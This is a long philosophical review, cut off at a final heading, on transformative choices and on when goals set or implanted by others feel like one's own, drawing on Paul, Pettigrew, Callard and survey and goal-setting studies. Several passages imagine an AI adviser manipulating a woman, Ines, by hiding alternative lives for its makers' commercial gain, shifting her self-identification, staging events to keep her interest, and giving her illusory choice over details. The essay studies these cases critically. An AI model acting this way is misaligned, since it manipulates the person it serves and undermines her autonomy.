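2. People are supposed to decide whether to have a child by imagining what being a parent would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what this is like before having a child.
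4. So a childless person can't assign a value to it, even a rough one.
5. So nobody can rationally choose to have a first child on this basis, or rationally choose to remain childless on it.

Paul objects to one way of deciding whether to have children, not to having them. She thinks looking after a niece doesn't help enough, because having one's own child is a different kind of experience. Rules for choosing under ignorance, such as taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, deal with unknown probabilities but still require values for the outcomes. Paul finds it bizarre that, if people went by statistics about how satisfied parents are, a woman who has always longed for a child might have to stay childless because of a survey average.

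She suggests choosing for the sake of revelation instead, by asking whether one wants to discover who one would become, whatever pleasure or pain that brings.

The fourth step seems too strong. People can give drowning a low rating without having drowned, and a man who can't bear noise or broken sleep knows something relevant about life with a baby. Paul can rightly reply that parenthood might be delightful or dreadful in ways the man can't foresee, but this shows only that his estimate will be poor. Revelation doesn't help Ines much either, because every life-changing option would reveal something to her, and finding out what prison is like is no reason to go there.

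### What the adviser can tell her

Ines doesn't know what life on the marsh would be like, how she would value it, or whether to go by her present values or the ones she would acquire.

The adviser can't do much to convey to Ines what the life is like. Paul thinks that even if someone's perfect duplicate had been through the experience and described it to her, she probably wouldn't learn enough. The adviser could show Ines a hundred hours of film and read her the diaries of other wardens, and she would still, like Mary, not know what the experience is like.

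Ines could still learn how much she would value the life. Paul concedes that if someone's perfect physical duplicate had a child and then told them what values to assign, they could use ordinary decision theory. She sets this aside as science fiction, which is reasonable in an essay for prospective parents. But an adviser that could predict Ines's ratings accurately would do the same job as the duplicate. If it told her that she would rate the warden's life 9 out of 10, she could use that number without knowing how February feels in the hut.

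But she would have to trust the number, and the doubt about the vampires applies here too. She can't check the prediction until the new life has changed her. If the adviser can influence what she comes to want, it can also make the prediction come true.

The adviser's knowledge doesn't help decide whose values should count. Suppose Ines rates the warden's life 5 now and will rate it 9 later. The later rating doesn't explain why the present Ines should defer to the later one. The best argument for deferring is that the later Ines will know what the life is like. But she will know only the life she took, and she will judge it by the values it gave her, so her knowledge won't make her neutral, just as knowing what it is like to be a vampire doesn't make vampires neutral.

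### Being glad afterwards

Many people would let the later judgment decide. Harman (2009) examines this way of thinking in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. Someone choosing between working on a paper and going to a film realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should, which seems sensible. But if a girl of fourteen is deciding whether to have a baby, knowing that she would love the child and be glad she had it would be a terrible reason to go ahead at that age.

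Harman allows that the young mother can reasonably be glad she had her child, even while admitting that everything would have gone better if she had waited. But that preference isn't reasonable for her yet at fourteen, because what it is reasonable to want depends on whom one loves, and she has no child to love. So a preference that will be reasonable later may be no guide now, even if one can predict it with certainty.

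The reasoning works for the paper because working is the better option, and that is why she will be glad. Harman lists ways this connection can fail. The gladness might rest on misleading evidence or be unreasonable in itself, as when a drug makes someone cheerful about ruining her life. It might come from love for someone who would not otherwise exist, or from being unable to identify with the person one would have been. So Ines needs to know why she would rate the marsh 9. Her gladness is good evidence for choosing it if she will be glad because the work goes well and the town stops flooding, but very weak evidence if she will be glad only because, after ten years, she can't imagine being anyone else. An adviser that knows the rating probably knows the reason too, and should tell her both.

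Economists and lawyers have met the same difficulty with nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) gives cases where this is clear. Luke, who has heart disease, wants to take his pills but forgets, and is glad when his doctor texts him. Thomas, however, has no settled view about an operation. He agrees to it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is content either way. Sunstein accepts that the doctor can't use Thomas's approval to decide which advice to give, and thinks the doctor must then consider Thomas's welfare more directly.

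In a reply quoted in Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context-dependent preferences*, Sugden (2018) points out that, on Sunstein's reading, any nudge that changes Thomas's decision makes him better off as judged by himself. At least for Thomas, then, the test can't rule out any nudge that works. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach a similar result for transformative choices, where people might be happy with either option. They think measures of welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

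Requiring later approval still rules out the lives that Ines would hate. Regret may mislead too, since Harman leaves open whether someone could reasonably regret what was in fact the best choice. But a Proposer who knows that Ines will be miserable has a strong reason to keep quiet about the marsh, while one who knows that she will be glad has learned much less than it seems.

### Two futures, both rated 9

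Suppose the adviser can see a second life that would suit Ines, in which she gives a long-term foster home to two young brothers in the town who need one. Here are her present ratings and the ratings she would give after some years of each life.

| Who is rating | Warden on the marsh | Fostering the brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Ines now | 5 | 6 |
| Ines after years on the marsh | 9 | 3 |
| Ines after years of fostering | 2 | 9 |

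Whether she becomes the warden or takes the boys, she will rate her life 9 and be relieved that she didn't choose the other. An adviser that judges choices by her later approval can therefore fully justify either life and has no reason to prefer one.

Asking which choice she would be gladder about doesn't help either. In the table she would be equally glad of both, but Harman argues that the comparison would be a poor guide even if she would be gladder of one. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just coping. If the mother has a fifth child, the whole family will be considerably worse off, but she will be intensely glad of the child. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. She would be gladder about the worse choice because love for a child is a more passionate feeling than gladness at having been prudent.

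So something else has to break the tie, and if Ines hears of only one life, the adviser breaks it by choosing which one to mention. It might choose the marsh because the adviser's makers sell flood insurance. Ines would never discover this from her own satisfaction, and a survey of a thousand users wouldn't reveal it either, since they would all report that the advice had been excellent. Another agent also decided which lives she could have when her application for the teaching course lapsed, but this time nothing has to go missing, because the adviser only has to leave out the brothers.

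Ines now slightly prefers fostering, by 6 to 5, and that preference would settle the choice if she were allowed to use it. The adviser can discount it by pointing out, correctly, that she will no longer have it once she is the warden. But it would grow stronger if she fostered the boys.

### Counting every self

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew tries to take into account the values of both the present and the later person. A long struggle over whether to adopt a child led him to think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. On his view, a person making a decision acts on behalf of all her selves, and should rate each possible life by a weighted average of the ratings that her selves within that life would give it. She must normally give every self some weight, but she may give more to her present self and less to a future self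 whose values seem alien to her.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, asks when it is legitimate to nudge people into choices that will change their values. He argues that it isn't enough for them to approve both before and after. Suppose a man rates becoming a parent 128 and staying childless 120, but if he adopts, his ratings will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet it would be strange to nudge him into a life that he will value so little. With three-quarters of the weight on his present self and the rest on his future self, parenthood scores 99 and childlessness stays at 120, so the nudge is ruled out, which seems right. Pettigrew concludes that a nudge is legitimate only if the weighted ratings favour it both before and after.

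For Ines, the same weights give the marsh three-quarters of 5 plus a quarter of 9, which is 6, and fostering three-quarters of 6 plus a quarter of 9, which is 6.75. Both future selves give a 9, so her present preference determines which life scores higher. This holds for any weights that are the same for both lives and give her present self some say. It seems a good answer to the adviser that told her to ignore her preference.

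But Pettigrew lets people give more weight to a future self in whom they recognise themselves. Suppose the adviser spends the winter introducing Ines to wardens she likes, until she can picture herself as one and gives that future self half the weight. The marsh now scores 7 and beats fostering, although she still rates it 5. The adviser has changed only how close she feels to the warden she might become, not her view of either life.

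Very enthusiastic future selves are another problem. Pettigrew's happy parent currently rates childlessness 12 and parenthood 8, but would rate parenthood 128 if he adopted. The weighted score for parenthood is 38, so the nudge passes. With those weights, any later rating above 24 would have been enough. A Proposer could therefore justify steering people towards something if it could make them enthusiastic enough about it. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, so Sally can ignore the values of the murderer the psychologists would turn her into. This exception doesn't rule out the implant in (d), because a delighted marsh warden's values aren't abhorrent.

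He does discuss a related danger, which arises when people have never settled how much their future selves should count. He objects to a nudge that makes a government, or any other actor with great power over a person's life, a co-author of her ends. He doesn't object to shared authorship itself, since nobody is the sole author of her ends. He also makes an exception where there is strong evidence that she would have given her future selves the same weight on her own. An adviser that knows Ines intimately might have that evidence, but she could hardly confirm it, and the adviser would be judging whether its own nudge was justified.

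### Working towards a value

Paul and Pettigrew both picture a single decision that separates an old self from a new one. Agnes Callard rejects this picture, as The Philosophers' Magazine explains. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, describes how the picture gets parenthood wrong. People who become parents imagine having children, read about it and watch how their friends manage, sometimes for years, and the moment when they say "let's go for it" is one stage of a longer change.

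Callard calls this kind of change aspiration. The student who turned over logs because he hoped to see what his teacher loved about beetles was an aspirant. Aspirants, Callard says, act on "proleptic" reasons. A woman who doesn't yet care for classical music might sign up for a class in it and get herself there each week with the thought of a good grade or a friend's company. Unlike someone who wanted only the grade, she would feel that she had missed the point if that were all she got, because she treats her present reasons as poor stand-ins for the ones that music lovers have. According to DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, Callard says that aspirants are "characteristically needy people", who rely on parents, teachers and coaches because they can see that their own grasp of the value is inadequate.

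This is probably the best account of how a received goal becomes one's own. The woman didn't invent the love of music and couldn't have chosen it with full understanding. But she has it because of her own efforts, and nobody bypassed her judgment, which improved as she went along. The account also makes Paul's problem easier, because she only has to decide each week whether to go back, knowing a little more each time, without having to judge the value of a music lover's life in advance.

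Not every change works like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of a transformation, and few people practise for that. Even a careful aspirant to parenthood can't have a child on a trial basis. Ullmann-Margalit would add that small steps can hide a big decision. Her *Opting* contrasts people who face such a decision openly with those who drift into it. From a distance, drifting can look very like aspiration, though presumably an aspirant knows what she is trying to become.

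Callard also may not need a special kind of reason. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, contrasts proleptic reasons with the more familiar idea of a partial grasp. If the music student already hears something good in a few pieces, an ordinary wish to hear more of it might explain why she takes the class. This matters more for the theory of reasons than for whether her goal is her own, because on either view she starts from something she can partly see for herself.

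A more serious worry is that a recruit to a cult can aspire too. He finds the leader's teaching hollow, takes this as a sign that he isn't ready, and works hard until it moves him. The leader tells him "You can't see it yet," just as a good violin teacher would. Callard explains how someone can come to hold a value through sincere effort, but that effort doesn't guarantee that the value is worth holding.

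### When the mentor picked the goal

A mentor often picks a student's goal. A biology teacher notices a boy who is patient and likes mud, and decides to make him a naturalist. If the boy comes to love beetles by looking at them himself, it would be absurd to say that the love is the teacher's. Suppose the adviser does the same with Ines. It suggests one morning a week on the marsh, then a course on water plants, then a month in the hut, and by the end she sees what it hoped she would see.

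Unlike the teacher, the adviser knew from the start that this would work. That knowledge alone does no harm, since predicting what someone will come to love doesn't make her love it. Whether the goal is Ines's own depends on how the adviser would have responded if she had begun to lose interest. The teacher wanted the boy to study beetles but would accept it if he turned to moths. Suppose Ines grows bored in March and becomes fascinated by the farmer's pumps. If the adviser promptly arranges for an otter to appear, and would have kept doing so until her interest returned, then her growing understanding was never going to decide whether she kept the goal. She has made an effort, but her goal is closer to the slow steering in (c) than to the boy's interest in beetles.

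A second sign is whether she can disagree with the adviser about the marsh. The adviser can fairly tell her "You'll see later" in the first month, but after five years she should have her own views, including some that are inconvenient for the adviser. If she wants open water for terns where the adviser planned reeds, and can explain why, she has learned to judge the marsh for herself. If she can still only repeat the adviser's reasons, she is relying on its judgment of what the marsh is worth.

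Ines could aspire to be a warden or a good foster mother to the brothers, and either goal could become fully her own. Even if a scrupulous mentor guides her honestly after offering her only the marsh, she will end up with a goal of her own, but the mentor will have chosen what kind of person she became.

It could avoid this by letting her begin both. She could spend some weeks of the winter in the hut, and some weekends looking after the boys while their present carers rest. Her ratings would shift as she got to know each life, and she would choose with a partial understanding of both. Paul would say that weekends with other people's children teach very little about raising one's own. That is fair, but Ines only has to learn enough to want to go further with one of the two lives. If she still can't decide and asks the adviser to pick, it will at least be choosing at her request, between lives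 she has started to know.

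## How ordinary people judge whether a changed or implanted value is one's own

Many arguments about received goals rely on what most people would say about a story. For example, philosophers assume most people think Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and Beth's isn't, because brainwashers gave it to Beth. Researchers have now asked thousands of people about stories like this. The answers also matter to Ines, because her sister and neighbours will treat her differently depending on whether they think she really wants to restore the marsh.

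### Changes for the better

Psychologists use "true self" for what people take someone to be "deep down", as distinct from that person's whole psychology. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe gave 130 people short stories about someone whose behavior had changed. For example, a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities starts treating them with respect, or the reverse. Participants said whether the change came from his true self, his "surface self" or neither. They attributed changes for the better to the true self more often than changes for the worse.

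Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans and found the same pattern, about half as strong. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that one factor explains after removing the effects of the others, was 0.39 in the original study and 0.20 in theirs. Each participant read about four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones, such as switching between a Mac and a PC. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the good changes, 2.14 of the bad and 1.46 of the neutral to the true self. The tendency was clear but had many exceptions. For example, when the character was a boss, 44% of participants attributed a change for the better to the true self, while 59% attributed a change for the worse to it.

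Both studies described the surface self as "the things that this person learned from society or others". This wording implies that what we get from others is superficial, which can't be right if everyone's first values come from other people. The stories also included little about why the person changed, so participants had to guess, and their guesses depended partly on whether they liked the result.

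Some critics suspect that people see their true selves as good because it flatters them. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, the psychologist Nina Strohminger replies that people show the same bias when they judge others. Lee and Feldman's participants rated the goodness of their own true self at 82.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the average person's at 71.8, which suggests that people favor themselves but also think well of other people's true selves.

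People's belief that the true self is good doesn't seem to come from a positive view of humanity. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, 280 Americans read about similar changes in a character and answered questions measuring their distrust of people in general. Some predicted whether the character would go back to his old ways, and others rated how true he was now being to himself. Distrustful people made different predictions from trusting ones, but they still tended to see the true self as good.

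### Whose idea of "better"

Lee and Feldman also repeated an experiment about politics. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how much a change showed someone's true self emerging. On average, liberals gave 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction, such as starting to care about global warming, and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction, such as becoming religious. Conservatives gave 5.57 to the liberal changes and 6.63 to the conservative ones. This effect of participants' politics was much larger than in the original study, perhaps because participants could call themselves independent, while in the original everyone had to choose a side.

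*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an earlier experiment about a man whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. In one version he feels a strong distaste for gay people but believes, on reflection, that homosexuality is acceptable. In the other he wants to sleep with men but believes, on reflection, that this is wrong. People who identify the true self with reason should say that his belief is part of it in both versions, and people who identify it with feeling should say so in neither. Liberals tended to say that only the tolerant belief was part of his true self, and conservatives that only the intolerant one was.

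Newman and colleagues propose that, other things being equal, people count whatever they themselves consider morally good as part of someone's true self. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that this is part of a wider habit of assuming that things have a hidden essence. In an earlier experiment, people who read about a nation with some good laws and some bad ones tended to think the good laws reflected what the nation really was.

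Endorsement theories don't describe these judgments well. Newman and colleagues discuss a study by Knobe and Erica Roedder with two versions of a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination, acts on it, and wishes he could stop. In the other, he believes in favouring his own race but feels a pull towards equality that he also wishes he could stop. People tend to deny that the first Jim values discrimination but say that the second values equality. Frankfurt would treat both pulls like the unwilling addict's craving, since each Jim wants to be rid of his.

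The good-reasons view of autonomy, which emphasises the ability to see what is worthwhile, fits these judgments less well than it may seem to, because participants go by what they themselves think is worthwhile. Liberals and conservatives read the same facts about a man and disagree about who he is deep down, so at least one group must be wrong. People who met Wolf's JoJo, the dictator's son, would probably make a similar mistake by insisting that he can't really be cruel underneath.

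This also weakens a common defence against paternalism, that someone should be left alone to pursue goals that are their own. If people are readier to call a goal Ines's own when they approve of it, they will be least inclined to leave her alone when they disapprove, which is when she most needs them to.

### Bill and Dr. Z

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) asked 240 people about a man named Bill who hates a Mrs. White, thinks calmly about what to do, kills her and wholeheartedly endorses the killing. Half of them read that Dr. Z, an expert at indoctrination, took Bill from an orphanage as a baby and arranged his childhood so that he would want her dead. The others read that Dr. Z had planned to do this, but a family adopted Bill instead, and he came to hate Mrs. White by chance. In the first group, 36% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared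 with 91% in the second.

Incompatibilists would say that people are reacting to the fact that Bill isn't the ultimate source of what he wants. Sripada suspected that they imagined Bill had been damaged. Participants also rated whether Bill had acted on false information or in ignorance of right and wrong, and whether the killing reflected the person he was deep down. In Sripada's statistical model, these beliefs accounted for 82% of the difference that Dr. Z made to judgments about Bill's freedom, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

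Another 120 people then read the Dr. Z version with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White, and had hopes and dreams like anyone else. Of these readers, 66% said he acted of his own free will. If Sripada is right, people care more about what manipulation does to the victim's mind than about somebody else having shaped it. A manipulator who did no damage could then give someone a goal that most people would accept as that person's own.

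Björnsson, in *Outsourcing the deep self*, objects to the wording of the questions. Two of the three statements about Bill's deep self mentioned Dr. Z, including one that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Someone could agree with this simply because Dr. Z caused the killing, without having any view about Bill's deep self. Björnsson removed the phrases about Dr. Z, recruited 361 people and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed two comprehension checks. This time, beliefs about bad information and the deep self left 43% of the effect of manipulation unexplained.

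Björnsson also compared statistical models that put people's judgments in different orders. On Sripada's account, people judge Bill's deep self first and base their judgment of his freedom on that. Models with this order fitted the new data much worse than models in which the judgment about the deep self came last. People seem to decide first that Bill isn't responsible, or that factors outside his control explain the killing, and then conclude that it didn't reflect his deep self. When Björnsson reanalysed Sripada's own data, Sripada's order fitted better, but the fit also improved when the model included a direct effect of manipulation, which Sripada had denied.

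Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, points out that people's answers to questions about someone's deep self only imprecisely reflect what they think. In Cova's simulations, this imprecision leaves part of the effect unexplained even when beliefs about the deep self cause all of it. That is a good reply to the 43% figure, but it doesn't settle which judgment comes first, and a small change in wording has already changed the result a lot.

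Björnsson's most useful suggestion for a theory of ownership is that when ordinary people talk about what someone wants "deep down," they seem to be thinking partly about where the desire came from. Philosophers who talk about a deep self usually mean some part of a person's present psychology, such as her values or higher-order desires. If Björnsson is right, ordinary people are closer to the historical theorists than to Frankfurt, even when their words sound like his.

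### What the manipulator did

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, examined the components of manipulation separately in seven experiments with 480 people each. In one of their six stories, Cedric is having breakfast outdoors when a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and Cedric falls backwards and dies. The researchers varied what the tourist foresaw, intended and did, and asked participants how much the businessman caused the death, acted of his own free will, and was responsible and to blame.

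Whether the tourist was a person or a pigeon did not reliably affect the businessman's rating, as long as nothing was intentional. It also didn't matter whether the tourist meant to drop the object or foresaw that the businessman would jump. Three other things did affect the rating. The table shows the businessman's average rating out of 7 in versions where he intends to kill Cedric.

| What the story adds about the tourist | Rating without it | Rating with it |
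|---|---|---|
| He wants to make the businessman jump up | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| He also wants Cedric to die as a result | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| He uses a drug that makes the businessman want to kill | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Only the drug brought the rating below the midpoint of 4. In the version without the drug, the tourist gets his way by splashing the businessman with hot coffee, knowing that this man would rather kill someone than be scalded. The coffee changes only the businessman's situation and leaves his reasoning in place, while the drug bypasses his reasoning.

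Based on these results, people would probably see a larger difference between an adviser that removes Ines's other options (b) and one that implants the goal (d) than between an adviser that hopes she will choose the marsh and one that doesn't care. This fits Mele's emphasis on bypassing. The slow steering in (c) is harder to place because it only partly bypasses her reasoning.

The smaller effects of the tourist's intentions seem to conflict with the view that a designer's plans don't affect whose goal it is. But Murray and Lombrozo found that a victim's intentions could also lower the manipulator's rating, so people may just be dividing blame between two culprits. Ownership isn't divided this way. For example, the adviser's wish to restore the marsh doesn't make Ines love it any less.

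### The goddess and the wallet

Cova tested cases like Ernie's, in which a goddess designs a person before birth. In the first study, 532 people read about Bill, who on his thirtieth birthday either kills his aunt for her money or gives away his inheritance to found a homeless shelter. In some versions, a goddess made his zygote, knowing for certain that he would do this. Of the people who read those versions, 88% held Bill responsible on balance. On a scale from -3 to 3, the goddess's involvement lowered his responsibility rating for the murder from 2.73 to 1.90. For the shelter, his rating was 1.82 without her and 1.66 with her, a difference that could easily be chance.

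A second study, with 1,111 people, used a milder act, in which Bill finds a wallet containing $500 and either keeps or returns it. People held Bill about as responsible when the goddess had designed him as when she only watched, with no reliable difference between the two. Cova then asked another 255 people about a Bill with no goddess in the story, and they rated him slightly more responsible for keeping the wallet than the designed Bill was rated (1.25 against 0.85). In both studies, a goddess who knew only what Bill would probably do had about the same effect as one who was certain, so people don't seem to be reacting to determinism.

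These results support the hard line on original design, including the conclusion that Ines owns her goal in (e). In the first study, 83% of those who read about a designed murderer said, on balance, that the killing came from his own desires and the person he was deep down, compared with 94% of those who read about a murderer nobody had designed. Most people therefore accept that a designed person's aims are his own. Some still doubt it, but the arguments about designers give little reason to.

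### How much of the verdict is approval

In a pilot study of 391 people, Cova used Sripada's story with the extra paragraph and added a version in which Bill saves Mrs. White. The table shows how many said, on balance, that the act came from Bill's own desires and the person he was deep down.

| | Bill kills her | Bill saves her |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Z raised him | 47% | 65% |
| Another family raised him | 74% | 91% |

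Saving her rather than killing her raises the figure by 18 points when Dr. Z raised Bill and by 17 when he didn't. Being raised by Dr. Z lowers it by 27 points when Bill kills her and by 26 when he saves her. So people's verdicts on whether a manipulated man acts from his own values partly reflect approval of what he does, but his history made a bigger difference in this study. This split is rough, because saving a life and taking one differ in more than how much people approve of them.

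If a survey asked about Ines in (d), many people would probably say that her goal is her own, because restoring a marsh is a good thing to do. They would probably be less willing to say so if the adviser had implanted a passion for poisoning herons. Anyone who feels sure that an implanted goal is authentic should therefore ask whether they would say the same if the goal were bad.

This is another reason to rely more on Beth's case than on Sally's, since horror at murder probably exaggerates the sense that Sally isn't acting on her own values.

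Many people deny credit to Chuck, the killer who receives Sally's kindness for a day, but Cova's participants gave Bill nearly as much credit for saving Mrs. White when Dr. Z had raised him as when Dr. Z had not. This is perhaps because the manipulators overwrote a character Chuck already had, whereas Dr. Z raised Bill from infancy. That would fit the view that overwriting a person's values matters more than choosing her first ones.

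### Whether philosophers should care

Mele doubts that the judgments of "untutored subjects" on complicated theoretical matters are worth much. He would rather ask people who have thought long and hard about free will and remain undecided. His worry is reasonable, because Björnsson excluded 41 people who denied that Bill had thought clearly, although the story says he had, and participants may have interpreted "deep down" in several ways.

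Björnsson notes that philosophers' reactions may follow their theories, since compatibilists and incompatibilists seem to notice different parts of the same story. People with no theory to defend provide a check on this. Sripada adds that people are bad at telling which feature of a story moved them, so a philosopher's confidence that it was bypassing, or determinism, isn't strong evidence that it was. Cova argues that responsibility is an everyday idea that philosophers didn't invent, and asks why anyone should worry about an argument whose first premise most people reject.

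Training may not remove the influence of approval, either. Mele predicts that some thoughtful, undecided people will excuse Ernie for poisoning his aunt but feel differently if he gives $200 to a homeless shelter. Cova points out that ordinary people showed the same pattern.

Surveys are useful for testing arguments that start from "most people feel", but they can't establish that a goal is someone's own, since a majority can be wrong about that. If people call a murderous value alien largely because murder is bad, their reaction is poor evidence that a value's history matters. But the drop that Dr. Z causes even when Bill saves a life can't come from disapproval of what Bill does, so it is better evidence for the historical view. Someone could reply that approval is part of what people mean by "true self". But then a stranger's true self would vary with the observer's values, so it couldn't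 tell us whether he governs himself.

It is also unclear how far the results hold outside the United States. De Freitas and colleagues compared Americans with people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people are more inclined to think of the self in terms of relationships. People in all four countries were about equally inclined to see the true self as good. This suggests that the true-self findings may hold elsewhere, but it doesn't show that people everywhere react to manipulation in the same way. Murray and Lombrozo included only participants in the United States, and Cova notes that some languages may have no everyday concept of free will to ask about. Someone who regards her parents' wishes as part of who she is might be less troubled than an American by a goal that came from her family, and more troubled by one that came from an AI adviser.

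## What studies show about taking up goals set by other people and by AI systems

The surveys about Bill and Dr. Z concern how people judge someone else's goals. Psychologists have also studied how people respond to goals they are given, including how hard they work for them and whether the goals come to feel like their own. Most of these goals are much smaller than the one about the marsh, such as listing a certain number of ideas in a few minutes. But experimenters can give many people the same small goal in different ways, which they can't do with a goal that shapes a whole life.

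### Telling and explaining

In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting opposite results about assigned goals. Latham found that people worked as hard for a goal the experimenter assigned as for an equally difficult goal they had helped set, while Erez found that they worked less hard for the assigned one. The two designed four experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and the three published the results in 1988.

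The results differed mainly because of how the experimenters spoke. Erez's experimenters told people curtly what the goal was, while Latham's also explained the reason for it. People who were given a reason for an assigned goal did about as well as those who had helped to set theirs, but people who were given no reason did worse.

This gives some support to marsh variant (a), in which the adviser offers the aim with reasons. But the experiments measured effort and commitment over a short session, and a student can list as many ideas as the experimenter wanted without making that a lasting aim. The experiments also compared giving a reason with giving none, so they don't show how much the quality of the reason matters.

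### Why she does it

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who founded self-determination theory, think people can make an outside goal their own to different degrees. Their scale has four steps, which Ines could go through with the marsh.

1. External regulation. She plants reeds because the adviser will stop paying her bills if she doesn't.
2. Introjected regulation. Nobody is threatening her, but she would feel guilty or ashamed if she stopped.
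3. Identified regulation. She thinks that protecting the town from floods is important.
4. Integrated regulation. She also sees how this fits with the other things she cares about.

They call the process internalisation. Intrinsic motivation, doing something because one enjoys it, lies beyond the fourth step. The second step describes the version of Ines whose mother went silent whenever she mentioned teaching, if that silence is why she feels sick at the thought of stopping.

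Deci and three colleagues tested what helps people move along this scale in a 1994 experiment with a dull computer task. They varied whether the experimenter gave a reason for doing the task, admitted that it was boring, and avoided pressuring language. Then they left people alone to see who would carry on. People carried on longer when the experimenter had done at least two of these things, and in that group, those who carried on longest tended to say that they felt free and saw some value in the task. When the experimenter had done fewer, people who carried on longer tended to feel less free. So one person can keep working at an assigned task because she has come to see the point of it, while another does so because she feels she ought to.

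In 1999, Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot adapted the scale to measure what they called the self-concordance of people's own goals. Someone lists her goals and rates how far she pursues each one because of outside pressure, because of guilt, because she believes in it and because she enjoys it. Each goal's score is the sum of the last two ratings minus the sum of the first two. With ratings from 1 to 5, scores run from -8 to 8. If Ines in (a) rates her marsh goal 1 for pressure, 2 for guilt, 5 for belief and 4 for enjoyment, its score is 6.

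The score ignores where a goal came from. This is sensible for ordinary goals, because people can love a business they inherited or hate one they founded. But on the morning after the implant in (d), Ines would answer 1, 1, 5 and 5, for a perfect score of 8. A manipulator who implants a goal could also implant the attitudes that produce a perfect score, just as they could implant endorsement.

The score is still useful for predicting whether people keep going. A 2021 meta-analysis by Joshua Howard and colleagues pooled earlier results from 344 samples of students. Believing in the value of schoolwork was especially closely linked to persistence. Studying out of guilt or pride was also linked to persistence, but to distress as well. Studying to gain rewards or avoid punishment was linked to neither persistence nor better performance. These are correlations, so doing well may also lead students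 to value the work.

Experiments usually report an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) cites meta-analyses that put the effect of goal-setting on behaviour at 0.34 and the effect of monitoring progress at 0.40. An effect of 0.34 means that someone who sets a goal will do better than someone who doesn't about 60% of the time. Professional coaching has a larger effect, 0.59, but that figure averages effects on performance, well-being and reaching goals. None of these figures measures whether people made the goals their own, since someone can reach a goal she never cared about.

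### Goals written by an AI

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on whether a goal from an AI feels like one's own. They asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals based on what they had written. The other half retyped, word for word, three goals that a language model had drawn from their writing.

| Measure | Wrote their own goals | Received the AI's goals |
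|---|---|---|
| Quality of the goals (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals are "mine" (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on two or more goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The quality score measures how specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound a goal is. The AI wrote better goals by these criteria, but people cared about them less. The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with little confidence in their own abilities than among confident people. Chi and colleagues think people who lack confidence are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

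Unsurprisingly, people who had just copied out a machine's sentences correctly said that the sentences weren't theirs. But copying can't easily explain why they also thought the goals reflected less of what they wanted, or why fewer of them acted. The researchers found that felt ownership statistically accounted for these differences in motivation. But participants rated ownership and motivation in the same session, so some may have disowned a goal because it didn't appeal to them.

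The AI condition is also closer to the curt instructions in Erez's experiments than to (a), because participants couldn't question, change or refuse the goals. Schimpf and colleagues tested something more like a conversation. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals with no help, after a written questionnaire, or after about 20 minutes with an AI coach called Leon. Everyone chose their own goals. Two weeks later, people who had talked to Leon reported more progress than those without help (3.45 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale), but not significantly more than those who had filled in the questionnaire (3.34). These figures cover only the 323 people who passed the attention checks and came back.

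Leon didn't change self-concordance, but people who talked to him felt more accountable for their progress, which statistically explained the small advantage over the questionnaire. On Deci and Ryan's scale, this is a mixed result. If Ines gets up at dawn because the adviser will ask how the planting went, the adviser has helped her act on her goal without making it any more her own. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that self-concordance may matter more over months than over two weeks.

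Research on AI writing suggests that more influence over their goals might have helped the people who copied them out. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people felt more ownership of AI-written text when they had more influence over it, but personalising the text alone made no difference. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people who wrote longer prompts also felt that the resulting stories were more their own. An adviser that knows Ines perfectly and hands her the ideal project may therefore leave her less attached to it than one that knows her less well but lets her argue. This would help an honest adviser, but a dishonest one could also use it, letting her argue about details such as the reeds so that she feels she chose the marsh project itself.

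### Asking a chatbot what is right

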